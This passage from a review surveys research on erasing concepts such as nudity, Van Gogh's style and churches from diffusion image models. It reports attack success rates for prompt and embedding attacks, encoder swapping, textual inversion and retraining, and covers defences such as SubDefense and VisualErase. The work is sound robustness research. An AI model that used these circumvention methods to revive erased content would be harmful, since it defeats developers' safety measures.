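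Pham and colleagues' embedding attack did much better, succeeding on 39.44% of nudity prompts, 28% of Van Gogh prompts and 36% of church prompts. Its success rates across the style and the four objects ranged from 24% to 48%. One reason is that such an attack can search a larger space. Another is that AdvUnlearn never changes the denoiser, which can still generate the concept as well as before if it receives a suitable signal.

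*BARRIER* (2026) reports an even wider gap in a different test set-up. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AdvUnlearn's nudity-erased model 3.40% of the time, and the embedding attack succeeded 66.31% of the time. The lower figure is more relevant to an online service that accepts only typed prompts, and the higher figure to a model that people can download.

### Whether a replaceable text encoder protects an open model

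Because AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, a developer can train it once and plug it into other models. Zhang and colleagues took the encoder they had trained for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and tried it in three others, with no further training:

| Model | Attack success, original encoder | Attack success, AdvUnlearn encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% |
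| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% |

The transfer worked very well for v1.5, a close relative of v1.4. Protogen and DreamShaper are customised models that differ more from v1.4, and on DreamShaper about two thirds of the original attack success rate remained. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024), which also edits only the text encoder, goes further, stating that once the encoder has lost a concept, "we can be sure that the concept is also erased" from any model that uses it. Its evidence is example pictures from ordinary prompts. The DreamShaper result shows that the guarantee doesn't hold under attack.

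A user who has AdvUnlearn's version of Stable Diffusion v1.5 can put the original text encoder back, which returns attack success to the 95.74% shown in the same table. Nothing else in the model has changed, so the swap restores the original exactly, without optimisation or training pictures. Keeping the original model private would not help a company much, because the first versions of Stable Diffusion use a text encoder that OpenAI had already published as part of CLIP, and anyone can download a copy.

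Anyone with an open model can undo AdvUnlearn by replacing one file, which is hardly more difficult than deleting the safety checker. Erasure was supposed to fix that weakness. ESD altered the denoiser instead, which has no off-the-shelf substitute if the developer releases only the erased version. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* argues more generally that changing the text encoder, or the layers where the prompt enters the denoiser, cuts the link between words and a concept but leaves the denoiser able to reconstruct that concept.

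When a company runs the model on its own servers and accepts only typed prompts, users can't swap the encoder or insert embeddings. The low success rates of text attacks against AdvUnlearn are then a rough estimate of what users could achieve. Farashah and colleagues similarly limit the claims for their own text encoder to attackers who write or optimise prompts, including those who can read the weights but not those who modify them.

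## What later tests found in erased models, 2025 and 2026

An erased model may fail to draw a church because it no longer can, or because it still can but steers away when a prompt mentions one. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) called the first case destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. The team, which included two of ESD's creators, tried to tell the two apart by testing the same models in several ways.

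### Testing one model in several ways

Lu and colleagues compared seven ways of erasing ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion v1.4. One was STEREO, a 2025 method that, like AdvUnlearn, searches for inputs that revive the concept and retrains the model against them. Another, RECE, repeatedly finds and removes embeddings that could regenerate the concept. A third, gradient ascent, is a cruder method that runs ordinary training in reverse to make the concept less likely.

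The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier found the erased concept. The last column gives its accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

| Method | Plain prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion | Finishing a begun picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
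| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

Pham and colleagues' embedding attack uses textual inversion. To test whether an erased model could finish a picture already begun, the team had the original model carry out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model the rest. In the noise test, they added fresh noise after every step so that the picture could drift, repeated this several times and kept the result closest to the concept.

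All five methods look successful on plain prompts. Textual inversion brought the concept back in more than half of RECE's pictures, but a developer who ran only UnlearnDiffAtk would have rated RECE highly. ESD-u did worse against extra noise, which involves no optimisation, than against UnlearnDiffAtk, though keeping the best of several tries raises the noise test's success rate.

STEREO's 21.2% is harder to interpret, because the original model had already produced a rough outline of the object before STEREO took over. When the original model ran only five steps, the figure was 3.2%. But gradient ascent, which damaged unrelated concepts about as much as STEREO did, reached only 3.2% even after the original model ran ten steps. The outline alone therefore doesn't explain STEREO's result, and STEREO probably preserved something that gradient ascent destroyed.

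Lu and colleagues also hid part of a picture and had the erased model fill the gap. A model erased with one method that had resisted textual inversion, with a rate of 6.2%, still produced recognisable pieces of *The Starry Night*.

### Related words that still lead to the concept

These tests show that something remains in many erased models, but reveal little about what it is. In *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (2026), Siyi Chen, Yimeng Zhang and colleagues looked for it in the token embeddings. They first posted the paper in April 2025 and revised it in October 2026. They consider it unsurprising that an optimiser can find a worst-case prompt that breaks an erased model. They argue that such prompts are opaque, so they explain little about how the concept persists and nothing about how to remove it. Zhang and Sijia Liu worked on both this paper and UnlearnDiffAtk, so the criticism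 covers their own method.

Their attack, SubAttack, also searches for an embedding that revives the concept, but it only allows blends of real vocabulary entries with no negative weights. This lets the researchers see which words contribute most. After finding one blend, they remove its direction from the whole vocabulary and search again, which forces the next blend to be at right angles to the first. Together the blends span a subspace.

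The words were related to the erased concept. For churches, they included activities that take place there and names from the Bible. In the original model, nudity was tied mainly to explicit synonyms. The more thoroughly erased models had lost many of these but kept indirect associations.

Chen and colleagues put the blends back into the original Stable Diffusion, where the blends worked more than 80% of the time for every concept and erasure method. This suggests that the erased models inherited the associations from the original. The team does not claim that it found everything that remains, or that only these directions would work.

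The defence, SubDefense, deletes the same directions from every token embedding:

$$v_{\text{def}} = v - \mathrm{Proj}_V(v)$$

Here v is a token embedding, V is the set of recovered directions, and Proj is the part of v that lies along them. In two dimensions, if v is (3, 4) and the recovered direction is the horizontal axis, the result is (0, 4). The word keeps the rest of its meaning but no longer shifts the prompt in that direction. The developer doesn't need to retrain the model.

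Chen and colleagues ran new attacks on models from which nudity had been erased, before and after adding SubDefense:

| Erased model | Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | UnlearnDiffAtk | 51.11% | 4.56% |
| ESD | SubAttack | 97.56% | 42.33% |
| ESD | Embedding attack | 85.11% | 75.67% |
| STEREO | SubAttack | 21.67% | 6.67% |

The team removed 100 directions from ESD and 20 from STEREO. ESD's FID rose slightly, from 18.23 to 19.20. Removing more than 100 directions from ESD cut the embedding attack's success rate to 8.89%, but the model's other abilities then deteriorated faster. The method's effectiveness also depends on the model. Removing 20 directions from Unified Concept Editing lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate only from 78.22% to 73.55%.

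To defend against the embedding attack, the developer must also apply the projection to the attacker's embedding, because it isn't in the vocabulary. Like AdvUnlearn's text encoder, this protects a model on a company's own servers but not a downloaded copy.

### Why one attack gives such different numbers

The 51.11% for UnlearnDiffAtk against ESD is well below the 76.05% that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023, but the two figures come from different tests, and ESD hasn't become any safer. The 2023 test used 142 prompts, while Chen and colleagues used 900 combinations of prompt and starting noise, with at least ten starting noises per prompt.

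The later tests also seem to have counted successes differently. In 2023, a prompt that produced the concept without an attack counted as a success, so an attack could never score below the no-attack rate. In the later results, attacks sometimes score lower. For churches erased with Forget-Me-Not, UnlearnDiffAtk scored 35.33%, compared with 51.56% with no attack.

The choice of classifier matters even more. Xiang, Miao Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, noticed that the usual nudity detector often flags censored or non-explicit pictures. When they replaced it with a vision-language model that looks for recognisable explicit nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate was 5.6% against ESD and only 39.8% even against unaltered Stable Diffusion. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, measured 92% for the same attack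 on ESD. Rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking methods, but comparisons within one paper are still useful.

### Does recovering a concept prove that the model kept it?

If an attack makes an erased model produce Van Gogh's style again, the information about that style may have come from the model's weights or from the attack itself. If the attack is made of ordinary words, the information almost certainly came from the weights. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, so five added tokens carry at most 78 bits, roughly as much as ten typed characters. This is far too little to describe a painter's brushwork to a model whose weights no longer contain that information.

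An optimised embedding is a list of 768 numbers that can hold much more information than a prompt written in words, and the attacker tunes it on pictures of the concept. Some of the recovered concept may therefore come from the embedding rather than from what the model still remembers. Pham and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits suggests that this effect is limited, but their models were small. SubAttack's blends fall between word prompts and freely optimised embeddings, since they are made of real words but can mix many of them in precise proportions.

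Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) give another reason for caution in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. These included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey because it learned the character from people's own photographs of him. A drawing of Mickey therefore doesn't prove that a model ever saw, or still holds, a particular image. It is better evidence that the model has the concept.

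If an erased concept returns after further training, the evidence that the model retained it is stronger when the new pictures leave the concept out. In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) continued ordinary training of erased models on data without the erased concept, and the concept came back. For instance, after SalUn had erased Van Gogh's style, training on pictures without that style restored it. The attacker doesn't need to know what the developer erased and can train on synthetic pictures.

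Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the way erasure methods train the model. One part of the loss pushes the concept away but never settles at a stable solution, while another keeps the model close to the original so that it can still make other pictures. The erased weights end up near the old ones, where ordinary training tends to pull them back. Their remedy is to train the model to memorise specific replacement pictures for the unwanted prompts, which gives the training a stable end point. They report that this resists their attack better.

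Deeb and Roger designed a test for language models that separates old knowledge from new more directly. They give an attacker some of the facts that a developer tried to remove, and check whether the attacker can use them to recover other removed facts that nobody could guess from the first set. If the attacker succeeds, the model must have kept those other facts. An equivalent test for images would retrain an erased model on some of a painter's works and check whether its output shows distinctive features found only in the painter's other works.

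### AEGIS and VisualErase

Li and colleagues observed that erasing one word does not erase related ones. After ESD erased "nudity", the model's predictions changed considerably for "naked" but barely for less similar words. Their 2026 method, AEGIS, therefore searches for an embedding near the centre of the whole group of meanings and trains the model to steer away from it. To protect other images, AEGIS limits how far the weights move, but only when erasure and preservation conflict.

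UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AEGIS on 8.45% of nudity prompts, compared with 64.79% for the version of AdvUnlearn that retrains the denoiser and 21.13% for the final version. AEGIS also had a lower FID than the final version (17.43 against 19.34). But the attack succeeded more often against AEGIS than against the final AdvUnlearn for Van Gogh (12% against 2%), and equally often for churches (6%).

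VisualErase works on pictures instead of words. For each picture that shows the concept, Xiang and colleagues made an edited copy without it, for example by adding clothes or turning a Van Gogh into a realistic scene. They then trained the denoiser to turn a noisy version of the first picture into the second. The required noise prediction is

$$\text{target} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

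where z with the subscript t is the noisy original, z with the subscript "ref" is the edited copy, and α and σ set how much picture and how much noise the mixture contains. Suppose one value in the original is 1.0, the noise is 0.5, α is 0.8 and σ is 0.6. The noisy value is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. If the edited copy has 0.2 at that point, the target is (1.1 − 0.16) / 0.6, or about 1.57. A denoiser that predicts 1.57 instead of the true 0.5 will recover 0.2, the value in the edited copy.

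The training covers both the original prompt and an empty one. The empty prompt matters because of an attack called TINA+, from the same group, which uses no text at all. It works backwards from a picture of the concept to a starting noise and has the erased model generate from there. For Van Gogh's style, the success rates were:

| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk | Embedding attack | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
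| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 44% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 46% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results for nudity were similar. TINA+ succeeded 44.9% of the time against AdvUnlearn, 47.5% against STEREO and never against VisualErase. VisualErase's picture quality was about the same as AdvUnlearn's (an FID of 15.5 compared with 15.4), and its pictures matched their prompts better.

TINA+ has the same weakness as the embedding attack, but to a greater degree, because the starting noise contains as many numbers as the compressed picture and could carry much of it. TINA+'s zero success rate against VisualErase shows that the noise doesn't produce the picture in every model. But it doesn't prove that VisualErase destroyed the concept, because VisualErase's training targets the route that TINA+ uses. When Xiang and colleagues trained with the original prompts alone, TINA+ succeeded 66% of the time.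 Their seven attacks did not include further training like that used by Yuan and colleagues, which would be a good independent check.

### Newer image models

Nearly all of these results come from Stable Diffusion v1.4, released in 2022. Li and colleagues repeated their tests on version 2.1, which has a different text encoder and training set, and found AEGIS easier to attack. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate rose from 8.45% to 26.76% for nudity, from 12% to 28% for Van Gogh and from 6% to 16% for churches. They suspect that the newer model's concepts are more entangled and so harder to remove separately.

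Chatthee and colleagues ran a preliminary test on FLUX, a more recent generator built on a different kind of network. They erased Barack Obama, Van Gogh's style and Mickey Mouse. After Unified Concept Editing, a classifier still found the target in 33% of pictures. ESD brought this to zero but badly changed other subjects, including Donald Duck. Their own method left the target in 1% of pictures and did less damage than either. They attacked only the v1.4 models, so the FLUX results cover plain prompts and don't show whether the erasure withstands attacks.

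In their v1.4 results, STEREO was also more robust than ESD but changed the model's everyday pictures more. The embedding attack brought back nudity in only 4% of cases with STEREO, against 69% with ESD. On a measure of how far the erased model's everyday pictures had drifted from the original's, STEREO scored 139.47 and ESD 13.94 (lower is better).

### Traces of unlearning in language models

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Yiwei Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), including Zhang, trained a simple classifier to tell from a language model's answers whether it had undergone unlearning. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, even when the questions were unrelated to the removed content, and larger models were easier to identify. The traces also appear in the model's internal activity. They are signs of the removal rather than of residual knowledge, but they could help an attacker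 by revealing that there may be something to recover. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that an attacker may be able to infer what a developer tried to remove even when no query retrieves it.

### "Deep" forgetting and what the law might require

In the talk slides *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Liu argues that unlearning requires "deep" forgetting, meaning that nobody can easily recover the erased knowledge. Alignment, by contrast, shapes a model's responses without removing the knowledge behind them. Liu compares shallow unlearning to a boy who is told to take out the rubbish but hides it in his room, where a dog given a small sample can sniff it out. The sample stands for a little further training on similar data. Liu lists whether an unlearned model truly forgets as an open question.

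Bogen and colleagues also separate removal from suppression, but they doubt that anyone can remove a concept in the way Liu wants. A developer can delete particular pictures from a training set and train a new model, but "Spiderman" is a pattern spread over many pictures, and it is unclear which to delete. If only the copyrighted images are removed, photographs of people in costumes remain. Removing everything related would also take out a lot of other material. They say that most methods for generative models only suppress outputs and resemble alignment more than unlearning.

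Whether suppression is enough depends on the law. If a statute requires a company to remove someone's data from a model, suppressing the output probably wouldn't comply. But in 2019 the European Union's highest court let Google meet "right to be forgotten" requests by hiding search results, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. Copyright is harder because courts decide case by case whether two works are "substantially similar", and no program can apply that test reliably. As for safety, developers can't control what people do with the harmless-looking outputs that even a perfectly erased model can still produce.

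Bogen and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to expect reasonable efforts rather than full compliance. For privacy, they expect regulators to judge suppression partly by how hard it is to extract the hidden information. Attacks such as UnlearnDiffAtk are meant to measure that difficulty.
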